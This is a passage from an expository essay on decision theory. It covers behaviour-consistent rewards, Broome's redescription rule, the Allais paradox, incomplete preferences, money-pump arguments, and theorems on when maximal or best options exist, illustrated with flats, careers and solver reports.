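Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell noted in 2000, in their work on inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring an agent's rewards from its behaviour, that a reward of zero in every state is consistent with any behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and a policy is optimal if it collects the largest expected total. If every reward is zero, every policy collects zero, so every policy is optimal. A constant reward of c per step is also consistent with any behaviour, since every policy then collects cT over T steps.

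The 0-or-1 function above must be defined separately for each policy, and it ranks that policy above the alternatives. A zero reward is a single function under which all policies are optimal, but only trivially, because none ranks above any other. Both kinds of function fit the twitching robot, which may value exactly those twitches above everything else or, as Grace notes of such an agent, may be indifferent between all outcomes. It would move the same way in either case, so behaviour alone does not determine preferences.

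Ng and Russell respond by adding criteria for choosing among the rewards that fit the observed behaviour. They favour rewards under which the agent would lose as much reward as possible by departing from that behaviour, and they penalize large rewards to favour simple solutions. They also cap the rewards, because multiplying every reward by ten would otherwise make the loss ten times as large without changing which policy is optimal.

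The criteria are sensible, but the observer chooses them. For example, someone who takes one of two nearly identical jobs may barely prefer it, but an analyst who looks for the reward that makes her choice most decisive will describe her as strongly preferring it.

### Limits on redescription

Describing options in fine detail is mainly a problem for observers. The mango-lover knows she cares about leaving a mango for others, and she can say so before she sees the basket. An observer who knows only her choices can make any choices fit a preference ranking by adding enough detail to the options, so the observer needs a limit on which details may count.

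The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an empirical limit, which is to balance fit against simplicity across all of the agent's preferences. Politeness does well by this standard because it explains why a guest leaves the last mango and the best chair, and predicts that she will leave the last slice of cake. But simplicity does not exclude strange preferences. "It likes swapping" is a simple, testable account of the swapper, since it predicts that the agent will also swap A for some new object D.

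Franz Dietrich and Christian List sort the properties that may influence a preference into three kinds. Some belong to the option itself, such as the sweetness of a mango. Some concern the option in its context, such as being the last mango in the basket, and others concern only the context, such as whether anyone is watching. With this classification, a theorist can state exactly which properties an outcome's description may include, but someone still has to choose them. Both the swapper and the polite guest would be inconsistent if only properties of the option itself were allowed, and neither would be if all three kinds were.

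John Broome counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If nothing makes it rational to prefer A after C to A at the start, they are the same outcome and the swapper's preferences are still cyclic.

Broome's example is a man called Maurice. He prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him, and he prefers staying at home to Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home when he could have gone climbing would be cowardly. His preferences seem to form a loop. They do not if home is two outcomes:

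home, having turned down Rome ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home, having turned down mountaineering.

Broome's rule permits this description if it is rational for Maurice to prefer the home at the top to the one at the bottom. His preferences are consistent if avoiding cowardice is a reasonable concern.

Redescribing the outcomes does not help the traveller who ranked cities by counting wins on price, weather and food. To break her cycle, "Amsterdam instead of Bangkok" would have to be a different outcome from "Amsterdam instead of Cardiff". But she will have the same holiday either way, and her three considerations give her no reason to care which city she turned down. Amsterdam is therefore a single outcome, and her preferences remain cyclic. So the rule allows one redescription and excludes another, which the axioms could not do.

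### Whether Broome's rule brings in values

Applying Broome's rule requires an independent view of which differences are worth caring about, a question decision theorists usually claim to leave to the agent. The rule is meant to choose between descriptions, and the swapper's preferences violate transitivity under one description and satisfy it under another. "Rational" in the rule therefore cannot mean "consistent with the axioms".

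A problem from the economist Maurice Allais shows how much can depend on this view. One of a hundred numbered tickets determines the prize. People choose first between L₁ and L₂, then between L₃ and L₄.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L₂ | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L₃ | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L₄ | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L₂ to L₁ and L₃ to L₄. Within each pair, the last column is the same for both lotteries and cancels out. The preference for L₂ then requires

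0.34 · u($2,400) > 0.33 · u($2,500) + 0.01 · u($0),

and the preference for L₃ requires the opposite inequality. No utility function satisfies both, so these people violate independence.

They might reply that winning nothing is worse after turning down a certain $2,400, because they would regret the choice. If "$0 with regret" is a separate outcome, the conflict disappears. For example, we can assign it a utility of −1, and assign 0 to an ordinary $0, 1 to $2,400 and 1.04 to $2,500. L₁ then has an expected utility of 0.9932 against 1 for L₂, and L₃ has 0.3432 against 0.34 for L₄.

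Under Broome's rule, this description is legitimate only if it is rational to want to avoid such regret. Two people can accept all the axioms and still disagree about whether the choices violate them, because they disagree about whether the regret is reasonable or silly, which is a question of values. Lara Buchak, whose theory the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, accommodates the choices by changing the theory of choice instead of adding a second kind of $0. In her theory, the outcome keeps its value, but how much it contributes to a lottery's value depends on what else the lottery might pay.

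Broome's rule requires fairly modest value judgements. To apply it, one has to judge that certain differences give no reason for a preference, but not that mangoes are better than apples or that safety matters more than money. Some of these judgements are easy. For example, an object that someone intends to resell at a fixed price is no better for having passed through two earlier swaps. It is harder to judge whether cowardice or regret gives a reason for a preference, and the rule can't settle those cases until someone makes that judgement.

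Broome accepts that his rule has this consequence. He argues that rationality cannot require only consistency, because consistency rules nothing out unless rationality also requires indifference between some outcomes. The swapper example supports him, since no sequence of swaps is inconsistent unless A counts as the same outcome each time it appears. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Broome also interprets utility as a measure of objective betterness, and suggests that one thing is better than another if and only if a rational person would prefer it. On that interpretation, judgements about what it is rational to prefer are already part of the theory, whereas they are an addition if utility represents only what the agent happens to prefer.

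The alternative is to let the agent draw the distinctions, so that two outcomes count as different whenever it is not indifferent between them. This brings in no outside values, but an observer can no longer find a mistake just by watching the agent choose, and has to ask it how it distinguishes the outcomes. If the swapper says that A after C is the same to it as A at the start, its preferences are cyclic by its own account. If it says that A is worth more after passing through C, it has to keep to that description in its other decisions, and should not pay as much for an A that has never been swapped.

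## Options that the preferences leave uncompared

A person can know all about two options and still have no view on which is better. Consider a graduate who could become a lawyer or a clarinettist, an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz. She knows the pay, hours and prospects of both careers, and prefers neither. She may be indifferent between them or have left them uncompared. Her choice of career will not reveal which, because she could choose either career in both cases.

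### The small-improvement test

A small improvement to one option can show whether someone is indifferent between two options or has not compared them, as the slightly better sum of money did in Gray's example. Suppose the law firm adds $100 to the salary. The graduate prefers this improved legal career, L⁺, to the original, L. If she was indifferent between L and the clarinet, K, transitivity requires her to prefer L⁺ to K as well. If she still prefers neither L⁺ nor K to the other, she was not indifferent, and L and K are uncompared.

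*Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2024) proves that the test is valid exactly when that step holds for the three options involved. The step fails for Rubinstein's agent, who cannot tell two numbers apart unless they differ by at least 1. That agent prefers 1.4 to 0.3 but is indifferent between 0.8 and each of them. So 0.3 and 0.8 would count as uncompared under the test, although the agent has compared every pair.

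The graduate's answers therefore have two explanations. Her preferences may be transitive but incomplete, or complete but not transitive. Van Hees and colleagues point out that a best option can still exist in the second case. If she is indifferent between K and both versions of the legal career, K and L⁺ are both best. If her preferences instead leave K uncompared with both versions, K and L⁺ are both maximal and neither is best. She should avoid L in both cases.

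In *Indeterminacy and the Small Improvement Argument*, Gustafsson (2013) objects that some of the comparisons in the test may be indeterminate. There may be no fact about whether the graduate prefers L⁺ to K, just as there may be no fact about whether a man with thinning hair is bald, but the test works only if she definitely does not prefer L⁺.

Sen distinguishes tentative gaps in preferences from assertive ones. A gap is tentative if the agent has not yet compared the options but might with more time or information, and assertive if she holds that nobody can rank them. A graduate who has never played in an orchestra may have a tentative gap, which a season of rehearsals could close. One who has tried both careers and thinks they have no common measure has an assertive gap. The small-improvement test does not distinguish the two, since in either case an extra $100 leaves the graduate without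 a preference.

*Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) recounts that economists have often defended completeness on the grounds that people choose in the end. The graduate will take up one career or the other, but if she becomes a clarinettist, we can conclude only that she did not prefer the law. Savage avoided the problem by working with the relation "is not preferred to", which is complete by construction because two options cannot each be strictly preferred to the other. Under this relation, the graduate's answers violate transitivity instead of completeness, because L⁺ is not preferred to K and K is not preferred to L, but L⁺ is preferred to L.

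### Maximal options when none is best

Three theorems in Sen's 1997 paper, numbered 5.1 to 5.3, relate best options to maximal ones.

First, as stated in the opening section, a best option is always maximal. If x is best, then x ≽ y for every y in the choice set, which rules out y ≻ x.

Every non-empty finite set of options has a maximal member exactly when the preferences are acyclic. The proof goes in both directions:

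1. Suppose some finite set has no maximal option. Start with any option in it, move to one strictly preferred to it, then to one strictly preferred to that, and so on.
2. The moves never run out, but the options do, so some option comes up twice. The moves between its two appearances form a loop, and the preferences are not acyclic.
3. Now suppose the preferences contain a loop. The options in the loop form a finite set in which each has another strictly preferred to it, so this set has no maximal option.

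Missing comparisons don't affect this result, because a gap cannot be part of a loop of strict preference. But the result can fail for infinite sets, which the next section covers. The number-choosing game, for example, has no loop and still has no maximal option.

Best and maximal options coincide if the preferences are complete. They also coincide if the preferences are transitive and at least one best option exists. To prove the second claim, let b be a best option and m a maximal one. Then b ≽ m, because b is best. Since m is maximal, b is not strictly preferred to it, so m ≽ b as well. For any other option y, b ≽ y, so m ≽ y by transitivity. Therefore m is also best.

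Without transitivity, an option can be maximal but not best even when a best option exists. Suppose an agent choosing among b, m and y is indifferent between b and each of the others but cannot compare m with y. Then b is best, and m is maximal but not best.

Sen illustrates the difference between best and maximal options with Buridan's ass, which in the traditional story starves between two haystacks because it cannot decide which to eat. On the usual reading, the ass is indifferent between the haystacks, so both are best and it has no reason to hesitate. Sen prefers to suppose that the ass cannot rank them, though it prefers eating from either one to starving. No option is then best, and an ass that waits for a best option starves, which is the only option that is not maximal. Eating from either haystack is a sensible choice, even though the ass cannot show that it is at least as good as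 eating from the other.

If the gap in its preferences is tentative, the ass could inspect the hay for longer. But inspecting is another option in the choice set, and the ass gets hungrier while it looks.

### Five flats and two criteria

Maximality rules out starving for the ass, but in other problems it rules out very little. Suppose someone is choosing among five flats and has scored each out of 10 for space and for location.

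| Flat | Space | Location |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 |
| B | 7 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 7 |
| D | 5 | 5 |
| E | 3 | 8 |

She prefers one flat to another only if it scores at least as high on both space and location and higher on at least one. B and C are better than D by this rule. In each of the other eight pairs, one flat has more space and the other has a better location, so she leaves them uncompared. A, B, C and E are all maximal, and no flat is best. Her preferences rule out D but don't determine which of the other four she should take.

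Having two criteria does not by itself create a gap in her preferences, since she uses the same two to compare B with D without trouble. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) makes the general point that incommensurability, its term for such gaps, is a relation between options, not between objectives.

She could compare every pair by giving space a weight w between 0 and 1, giving location the weight 1 − w, and adding the two weighted scores.

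| Flat | Weighted score | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 + 7w | 3.4 | 5.5 | **7.6** |
| B | 5 + 2w | 5.4 | 6.0 | 6.6 |
| C | 7 − w | 6.8 | **6.5** | 6.2 |
| D | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| E | 8 − 5w | **7.0** | 5.5 | 4.0 |

E is best if w is below 0.25, C is best between 0.25 and 0.625, and A is best above 0.625. E and C tie at 0.25, and C and A tie at 0.625.

No weight gives B the highest score, even though no flat on the list is better than B by her original rule. B scores at least as high as C only if 5 + 2w ≥ 7 − w, so w must be at least 2/3. B scores at least as high as A only if 5 + 2w ≥ 2 + 7w, so w can be at most 3/5. No weight satisfies both conditions.

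Whether she should drop B depends on what the scores mean. If they only rank the flats on each criterion, she may change them as long as the rankings stay the same. Suppose she lowers C's score for space from 6 to 4 and D's from 5 to 3.5. With equal weights, B now scores 6 and A, C and E score 5.5 each, so B wins. The argument for dropping B therefore depends on the distances between scores. A tenant who needs a space score of at least 7 for her piano, and then wants the best location, would also choose B.

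If the distances do matter, and she is willing to judge a lottery by its average scores, a lottery can beat B. A 0.35 chance of A and a 0.65 chance of C averages 7.05 for space and 5.25 for location, both higher than B's scores. B is maximal among the five flats but would not be if she could also choose this lottery.

The example also shows that maximality rules out fewer options when fewer pairs can be compared. Suppose the tenant can narrow w to a range but not to a single value. She prefers one flat to another if the first scores at least as high for every weight in the range and higher for some.

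| Weight on space | Uncompared pairs | Maximal flats |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.5 | 0 | C |
| Anywhere from 0.5 to 0.65 | 3 | A, C |
| Anywhere from 0.5 to 0.75 | 4 | A, B, C |
| Anywhere from 0 to 1 | 8 | A, B, C, E |
| No comparisons at all | 10 | A, B, C, D, E |

An option is excluded from the maximal set only if another option beats it, so removing comparisons can add maximal options but never remove any. In the last row every flat is maximal, so maximality doesn't help to choose between them. In the third row B is maximal because neither A nor C scores higher than B at every weight in the range, even though at each weight at least one of them does.

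### Closing the gaps or living with them

If the gaps are tentative, the tenant can try to fill them by making more comparisons. She could visit A again and time the journey to work. Each comparison she adds reflects her own preferences and may shorten the list of maximal flats.

Someone choosing a flat can have a preference between two flats without having already compared them. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defines a preference as a disposition to rank two options in a certain way if one were to compare them. His analogy is a calculator, which can work out the sum of any two numbers without storing every sum.

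Pressing people for an answer is less reliable. According to *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018), stated preferences change over very short periods. Random changes could be compatible with an underlying complete ranking, but some changes are systematic and depend on how the options are presented. If an interviewer insists on an answer, it may therefore reflect the wording or layout of the questionnaire more than the tenant's preferences.

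Forced answers can also make a consistent person look inconsistent. Suppose an interviewer makes the tenant choose from every pair. She truthfully picks B over D. She can't compare A with either of them, but she has to answer, so she picks D over A and A over B. Her answers form the loop B ≻ D ≻ A ≻ B, although her preferences contain no loop. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes this criticism of the data that developers use to align AI systems with human values, because the people who supply it usually have to prefer one of two answers.

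Fixing the weights produces a complete and transitive ranking. This is attractive for a housing office, which has to treat hundreds of applicants alike and explain its decisions. Anyone can check the arithmetic and argue about the weights in advance. But the result may depend on precision that nobody has. With a weight of 0.62 on space the office should choose C, and with 0.63 it should choose A. If the tenant has no reason to prefer one of these weights to the other, the ranking of A and C comes from the formula rather than from her preferences.

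A more cautious remedy is to keep the gaps and represent them exactly. No single utility function can do this, because any two numbers are comparable. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) accordingly lists completeness among the necessary conditions for a utility function. A family of functions, U, can represent the gaps by unanimity:

x ≽ y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U.

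Each range of weights in the table above is a family of this kind, with one function for each weight. If the functions rank two options differently, the preferences leave those options uncompared.

Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that this method works for lotteries if an agent's preferences are transitive and satisfy the independence axiom and a form of continuity. There is then a family of utility functions such that she weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the family. Their result drops only one axiom of expected utility theory, completeness, which the game theorist Robert Aumann thought perhaps the most questionable. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) obtains a similar family in a quantum setting and notes that it is in general uncountable, so an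 agent could not list its members.

The representation adds no comparisons, but it has a surprising consequence for lotteries. A lottery that gives A with probability 0.35 and C with probability 0.65 has a higher expected score than B for every weight, so the tenant must prefer the lottery to B even though she prefers neither A nor C to B.

*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) treats this as a reason to change the theory. Under its Negative Dominance axiom, someone who prefers one lottery to another must prefer at least one possible outcome of the first to at least one possible outcome of the second. The paper proves that this axiom is incompatible with independence when preferences are incomplete and the set of outcomes is rich enough, and it recommends giving up independence. A defender of independence can reply that the lottery is a reasonable compromise before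 it is run, even if neither of its results is. Anyone who adopts a family of utility functions has to accept that reply.

The last remedy is to choose any maximal option. This requires no new comparisons or weights, and it suits people who must act before they have finished judging, as Sen emphasises. If the tenant takes E, no one can fault her choice on the basis of her own preferences alone, because she ranks nothing above it. But those preferences give her no reason to take E rather than A, and a series of such choices can leave her with an outcome she does not want.

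### Trading down to a worse option

Suppose the tenant has signed for B. An agent offers to swap it for A, and she accepts because she cannot compare the two. The agent then offers to swap A for D, and she accepts for the same reason. She now has D, which has the same location score as B and less space. She considers D worse than B, although neither swap gave her a flat she considered worse than the one she had.

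Her preferences among the flats are transitive, so this money pump does not exploit a loop. They also satisfy Suzumura consistency, which forbids any chain of weak preferences from x to y when y is strictly preferred to x. Van Hees and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher Richard Bradley, say that this condition rules out money pumps. It rules out those in which the victim considers each new option at least as good as the last, but the tenant never judged A at least as good as B, so the condition does not protect her.

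So far the argument shows only that she may end up with D. She could have refused either swap. If she knew about both offers in advance, she might also have seen the danger. Gustafsson argues that she should then have refused the first:

1. Giving up B and ending with D is irrational, since D is a worse version of something she could have kept.
2. If the sequence is irrational and her preferences are not at fault, at least one choice in it must be irrational.
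3. Taking D cannot be the irrational choice. By then she has only A and D to choose from, and she prefers neither.
4. So giving up B is irrational. It remains irrational even if she goes on to keep A, because the rationality of a choice cannot depend on what she in fact does later.

A cautious tenant therefore keeps B, and the scheme fails. Gustafsson then constructs a sequence of offers, the Precaution Money Pump, in which the tenant loses money because she is cautious.

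His scheme also applies to the graduate. Suppose she holds an offer from the law firm, L. Let L⁻ be the same job with $100 less pay, L⁻⁻ the job with $200 less, and K⁻ the clarinet career with $100 less. She cannot compare any version of the legal career with any version of the clarinet career. She knows in advance that she will receive up to four offers.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
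|---|---|---|
| 1 | L⁻ | She receives offer 2 |
| 2 | L⁻⁻ | She receives offer 3 |
| 3 | K | She receives offer 4 |
| 4 | K⁻ | She keeps L |

To decide about the first offer, she works backwards from the last:

- At offer 4 she chooses between K⁻ and L. She cannot compare them, so she might take either.
- At offer 3, refusing might leave her with K⁻, which is worse than K, and could not lead to anything she prefers to K. She accepts K.
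- At offer 2, refusing would therefore lead to K. She cannot compare K with L⁻⁻, so she might accept or refuse.
- At offer 1, refusing might leave her with L⁻⁻, which is worse than L⁻, and could not lead to anything she prefers to L⁻. She accepts L⁻.

She has lost $100, although she could have kept L by refusing all four offers. Given Gustafsson's assumptions, she was rationally required to accept, whereas the tenant merely happened to choose badly. He also assumes that rational preferences must not cause such trouble in any possible situation, so it doesn't matter that nobody is likely to make these offers.

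The argument depends on Decision-Tree Separability, Gustafsson's name for the assumption that only the options still available matter to a choice. This assumption is why taking D could not be irrational once B was gone, and why the graduate might take K⁻ at the fourth offer after refusing K at the third.

*There are no coherence theorems* rejects this assumption and lets choices depend on what the agent has already declined. The agent can follow the rule of never choosing an option that is strictly worse than one she turned down earlier. The tenant who gave up B will refuse D. The graduate who refused L⁻ will not accept L⁻⁻, and if she refuses K she will not accept K⁻. She can foresee this at the first offer, so refusing that offer carries no risk. She ends up with L or K and loses nothing.

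Gustafsson anticipates a version of this reply in which the agent settles such choices with a fixed tie-breaking rule. He grants that his argument fails if breaking the rule would be irrational. But he thinks the tenant's reason for following it is mistaken, since the loss of B is a sunk cost by the time she considers D. Later in the book, he defends the assumption against agents who avoid money pumps by sticking to a plan.

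The comparison with sunk costs is not entirely fair. People who reason from sunk costs go wrong when they accept something worse because of what they have already spent, like someone who sits through a film she hates because she paid for the ticket. When the tenant refuses D, she keeps A, which she never judged worse than D, and she uses the past only to choose between two options that her preferences leave uncompared.

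Another objection is that the rule implicitly completes her preferences. Once she has swapped B for A and refused D, she acts just like someone who ranks A at least as high as B, and B above D. That ranking fits these choices, but not everything the rule allows. A tenant who starts with A and has never been offered B may swap A for D. A single transitive ranking that permitted both swaps would place A at least as high as B and D at least as high as A. It would therefore place D at least as high as B, which contradicts ranking B above D. An observer can recover a complete ranking only by treating "D after giving up B" and "D without ever having had B" as different outcomes, the kind of redescription criticized in the previous section as too easy.

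The rule also requires a good memory. A tenant who forgets that she once had B has no reason to refuse D.

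## Checking that a best option exists

The tenant could be certain that one of her five flats was maximal before she looked at any scores, because her list was finite and her preferences contained no loop. A shopper who can buy any quantity of rice has infinitely many options, so the absence of loops does not guarantee that one of them is maximal. The same is true for the player of the number-choosing game.

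### Finite choice sets

If a set of options is finite and non-empty, and the preferences over it are acyclic, then it has a maximal option. Sen proved this result, and *A class of dissimilarity semimetrics for preference relations* (2022) restates it as a lemma. If the preferences are also complete, the maximal option is best.

Rubinstein proves the result for complete and transitive preferences by adding one option at a time, and his proof also gives a method for finding a best option. We go through the list with a current favourite and replace it whenever the next option is strictly better. With n options, this takes n − 1 comparisons. Transitivity ensures that the final favourite is at least as good as every other option.

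If the preferences are only acyclic, one pass can give the wrong answer. Suppose an agent prefers x to y and y to z, but is indifferent between x and z. He meets them in the order z, x, y. He keeps z when he meets x, then swaps z for y, and finishes with y although x is better. A second pass corrects this. Because the preferences have no cycles, he can never return to an option he has swapped away, so repeated passes over a finite list must end.

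### Compactness and continuity

If there are infinitely many options, checking them one by one never finishes. Guaranteeing that a best option exists then requires a compact set of options and continuous preferences.

When finitely many quantities describe an option, a choice set is compact if it is bounded and closed. It is bounded if no quantity can grow without limit. It is closed if it contains its own edges, meaning that any point that options in the set approach ever more closely is also in the set.

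Suppose the shopper has $60, rice costs $2 a kilo and oil costs $5 a litre. She can buy at most 30 kilos of rice or 12 litres of oil, so her choice set is bounded. She may spend the whole $60, so it is also closed. Rubinstein shows that the same holds for any positive prices. If oil were free, the set would be unbounded, and if she had to spend less than $60, it would not be closed.

A set of options can include both its endpoints and still have no best option, because a point between them is missing. Suppose someone must choose a fraction between 0 and 1 inclusive, and wants the one closest to √½, which is about 0.7071. No fraction equals √½, so whichever she picks, another is closer.

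A utility function is continuous if it has no jumps, so that a small enough change in the option changes its utility by as little as one likes. By the extreme value theorem, if S is non-empty and compact and U is continuous on S, then some option in S has the highest utility.

*Lecture III* (2023), a set of mathematics notes for economists, gives a proof that shows where each condition is used. The utilities have a finite supremum s, so there is a sequence of options whose utilities converge to s. Because S is compact, a subsequence of these options converges to an option x in S. Because U is continuous, the utilities along that subsequence converge to U(x), so U(x) = s.

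The theorem promises at least one best option, but the optimum may be trivial, since a constant utility function is continuous too.

### Preferences without a utility function

An agent who cannot rank some pairs of options has no utility function to maximize. *Maximal elements of Acyclic Relations on Compact Sets* (Bergstrom, 1975) and *On the existence of maximal elements* (Walker, 1977) give a theorem that applies directly to strict preference.

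It uses the general definition of compactness. A set of options is open if, for each option in it, all sufficiently close options in S are in it too. A collection of sets covers S if every option in S belongs to at least one of them. S is compact if, whenever a collection of open sets covers S, finitely many of those sets are enough to cover it. *Lecture III* explains the definition as an attempt to capture a kind of finiteness.

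Let L(x) = {z ∈ S : x ≻ z} be the set of options worse than x. *A Note on Maximal Elements for Acyclic Binary Relations* (Zuanon, 2009) states essentially this theorem: if S is non-empty and compact, strict preference is acyclic, and L(x) is open for every x in S, then S has a maximal option.

1. Suppose S has no maximal option. Then for every z in S there is some x in S with x ≻ z, so z belongs to L(x).
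2. The sets L(x) therefore cover S, and each of them is open.
3. Since S is compact, finitely many of them, L(x₁), …, L(xₙ), also cover S.
4. The options x₁, …, xₙ form a finite set and the preferences are acyclic, so one of them, xⱼ, is maximal among the n. None of the others is strictly preferred to it, so xⱼ belongs to none of L(x₁), …, L(xₙ).
5. But xⱼ is in S, and those sets cover S. This is a contradiction, so S has a maximal option.

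Rubinstein uses the same argument to show, without mentioning utility, that a shopper's problem has a solution. He assumes that preferences are complete and transitive, but steps 1 to 5 do not use completeness.

The theorem also covers many choice sets at once. *Existence of maximals via right traces* (Quartieri, 2021) quotes Walker's remark that economists usually want a maximal option in every set in a family. The shopper faces a new choice set whenever a price changes, and she can rely on the theorem each time without checking her preferences again.

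The tenant's rule for comparing flats does not satisfy the openness condition. Suppose flats can have any scores from 0 to 10. A flat with 7 for space and 4 for location is worse than one with 7 for space and 5 for location. But if its space score rises by any amount, however small, it is no longer worse.

An older result, which Quartieri traces to a 1945 article by the mathematician Alexander Wallace, covers her case. If weak preference is transitive and, for each x, the options at least as good as x form a closed set, then every non-empty compact set has a maximal option. The flats scoring at least 7 for space and at least 5 for location do form a closed set.

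She could also find a maximal flat by adding the two scores and taking the highest total. The total is continuous, so the extreme value theorem applies. If she prefers one flat to another, the preferred flat has the higher total, so she prefers no other flat to the one with the highest total. *On the existence of undominated elements of acyclic relations* (Salonen and Vartiainen, 2010) treats a function like this as a one-way representation, in which a preferred option always gets a higher number but a higher number does not imply a preference.

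### Removing one condition at a time

Each of these problems breaks one condition of the extreme value theorem and has no best option.

| Choice set | Utility | Missing condition | Supremum of utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| All x ≥ 0 | x | Boundedness | None that is finite |
| 0 ≤ x < 1 | x | Closedness | 1, but 1 is not an option |
| 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | x below 1, and 0 at x = 1 | Continuity | 1, but no option has utility 1 |

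When the choice set is unbounded, the description may have left out a limit. Suppose a baker earns $1 for each loaf, and the description omits the oven's capacity. If the oven can bake at most 400 loaves a day, the best number is 400. Because the limit determines the answer, it has to be the oven's actual capacity, not a figure chosen to make the problem solvable. The mistake may instead be in the utilities. If the price per loaf falls to 1 − x/1000 dollars when the baker sells x loaves, revenue is x(1 − x/1000), which is highest at 500 loaves even if the oven has no limit.

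When a choice set leaves out its boundary point, the rules need a closer look. Suppose a bidder must offer more than $100 and wants to pay as little as possible. If the auctioneer meant "at least $100", $100 belongs in the choice set and is the best bid. If not, bids probably come in whole cents, and $100.01 is best.

A jump in utility may also be an error, for example if the 0 at x = 1 merely fills a gap in a table, but some jumps are real. Suppose a driver wants to park a van as near as possible to the edge of a quay, where x is her position along the last metre and the van goes over at x = 1. Her utility is x before the edge and 0 at or past it. The unrealistic assumption here is that she has perfect control. Suppose instead that the van stops up to 1 centimetre either side of her target, with all errors equally likely. Aiming for 0.99 has an expected utility of 0.99. Aiming for 0.995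 has a one in four chance of sending the van over, which lowers expected utility to about 0.74. Expected utility rises with the target up to 0.99 and falls after it, so 0.99 is the best target.

Whether a best option exists when utility jumps can depend on the direction of the jump. Dean's *Utility Maximization 2* lists *The Price Is Right* as an example of preferences that are not continuous. In this television game, contestants guess a price, and the closest guess that does not exceed it wins. Suppose guesses can go up to 2, and a guess x has utility x if it is at most 1 and utility 0 if it is higher. Utility drops to 0 just above 1, but 1 is still the best guess.

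Bergstrom and Walker's condition explains the difference. Going over the quay at x = 1 is worse than parking at 0.5, but stopping just short of the edge is better. The set of positions worse than 0.5 is therefore not open, which violates the condition. In the guessing game, a guess of 1.001 is worse than 0.5 and so are the guesses very close to it, so the jump doesn't violate the condition.

Salonen and Vartiainen show how openness can fail without any utility function. Suppose a walker on a circular path with a radius of 1 kilometre prefers each spot to the one exactly 1 kilometre behind it, going clockwise, and has no other strict preferences. The path is 2π kilometres long, and no whole number of 1-kilometre steps makes a whole number of laps, so her preferences contain no loop. The path is compact, but every spot has a better one a kilometre further on. Openness fails because only one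 point is worse than any given spot, and a single point is not an open set on the path. Treating her missing comparisons as indifference would not create a best spot, since her strict preferences would stay the same.

Acyclicity cannot be dropped either. The traveller's three cities satisfy the other conditions, because every finite set is compact and all its subsets are open, but her preferences form a loop, so no city is maximal.

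These theorems give sufficient conditions, so a problem that fails a check may still have an optimum. For example, −x² has a maximum at 0 over the real numbers, even though that choice set is unbounded. In *Characterization of the existence of maximal elements of acyclic relations*, Alcantud (2002) replaces compactness with a weaker condition that depends on the preferences, and proves that when preferences are acyclic, a maximal option exists exactly when the resulting conditions hold.

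### What a solver reports

Linear programming means maximizing a weighted sum of quantities subject to limits on other weighted sums. Software for it can return an optimum, but it can also report that the problem is infeasible, meaning that no option satisfies all the limits, or unbounded, meaning that the sum being maximized can be made arbitrarily large.

Suppose a workshop makes x ≥ 0 tables and y ≥ 0 chairs, and its profit is 3x + 2y. Changing one constraint is enough to produce each report.

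| Constraints | Report |
|---|---|
| x ≤ 3 and x + y ≤ 4 | Optimum: x = 3, y = 1, profit 11 |
| x ≤ 3, x + y ≤ 4 and x + y ≥ 5 | Infeasible |
| x ≤ 3 | Unbounded |

An infeasible problem has an empty choice set, which is why the existence theorems require a non-empty one. The fix is to relax a constraint or accept that the demands conflict. A problem is unbounded when the profit can increase without limit. A problem with an unbounded choice set can still have an optimum, as when minimizing cost over all quantities from zero upwards gives an optimum at zero.

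The number-choosing game is the linear program that maximizes x subject to x ≥ 0, and a solver should report it as unbounded. If the solver returned the largest number its memory could hold, that answer would reflect a limit of the computer, not of the problem. The correct result shows that no best number exists, but a player who has to name a number must still choose one.

Three reports (optimal, infeasible and unbounded) are enough for linear programming. Linear constraints include their boundaries, and a linear profit cannot level off toward a value it never reaches, so if the profit is bounded above on a non-empty choice set, some option attains the maximum. Other problems need a fourth report, for a supremum that is finite but not attained. This happens when maximizing x over the numbers below 1, because the choice set excludes 1. It also happens when maximizing x/(1 + x) over all x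 ≥ 0, where the choice set is closed but the utility approaches 1 without reaching it.

### Having an optimum and having a utility function

A person can have a best option although no utility function represents her preferences. Lexicographic preferences rank options by one quality and use a second quality only to break ties, much as a dictionary looks at the second letter only if the first letters match. Let each option be a pair (a₁, a₂) of numbers from 0 to 1, so that the choice set is a unit square. Then

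(a₁, a₂) ≻ (b₁, b₂) if a₁ > b₁, or if a₁ = b₁ and a₂ > b₂.

The best option is plainly (1, 1). Rubinstein proves that no real-valued utility function represents the ranking:

1. Suppose U does. For every number a from 0 to 1, (a, 1) ≻ (a, 0), so U(a, 1) > U(a, 0). The numbers between these two utilities form an interval.
2. If b > a, then (b, 0) ≻ (a, 1), so the interval for b lies entirely above the interval for a. No two intervals overlap.
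3. Every interval contains a fraction, and since the intervals don't overlap, each contains a different one.
4. There is an interval for every real number from 0 to 1, and these numbers are uncountable, meaning that no numbered list can include them all. But a numbered list can include all the fractions, so there are too few fractions to go round.

The proof uses only the values 0 and 1 of the second quality, and Dean's version of the example gives that quality just two values. So even a yes-or-no tie-breaker can rule out a utility function.

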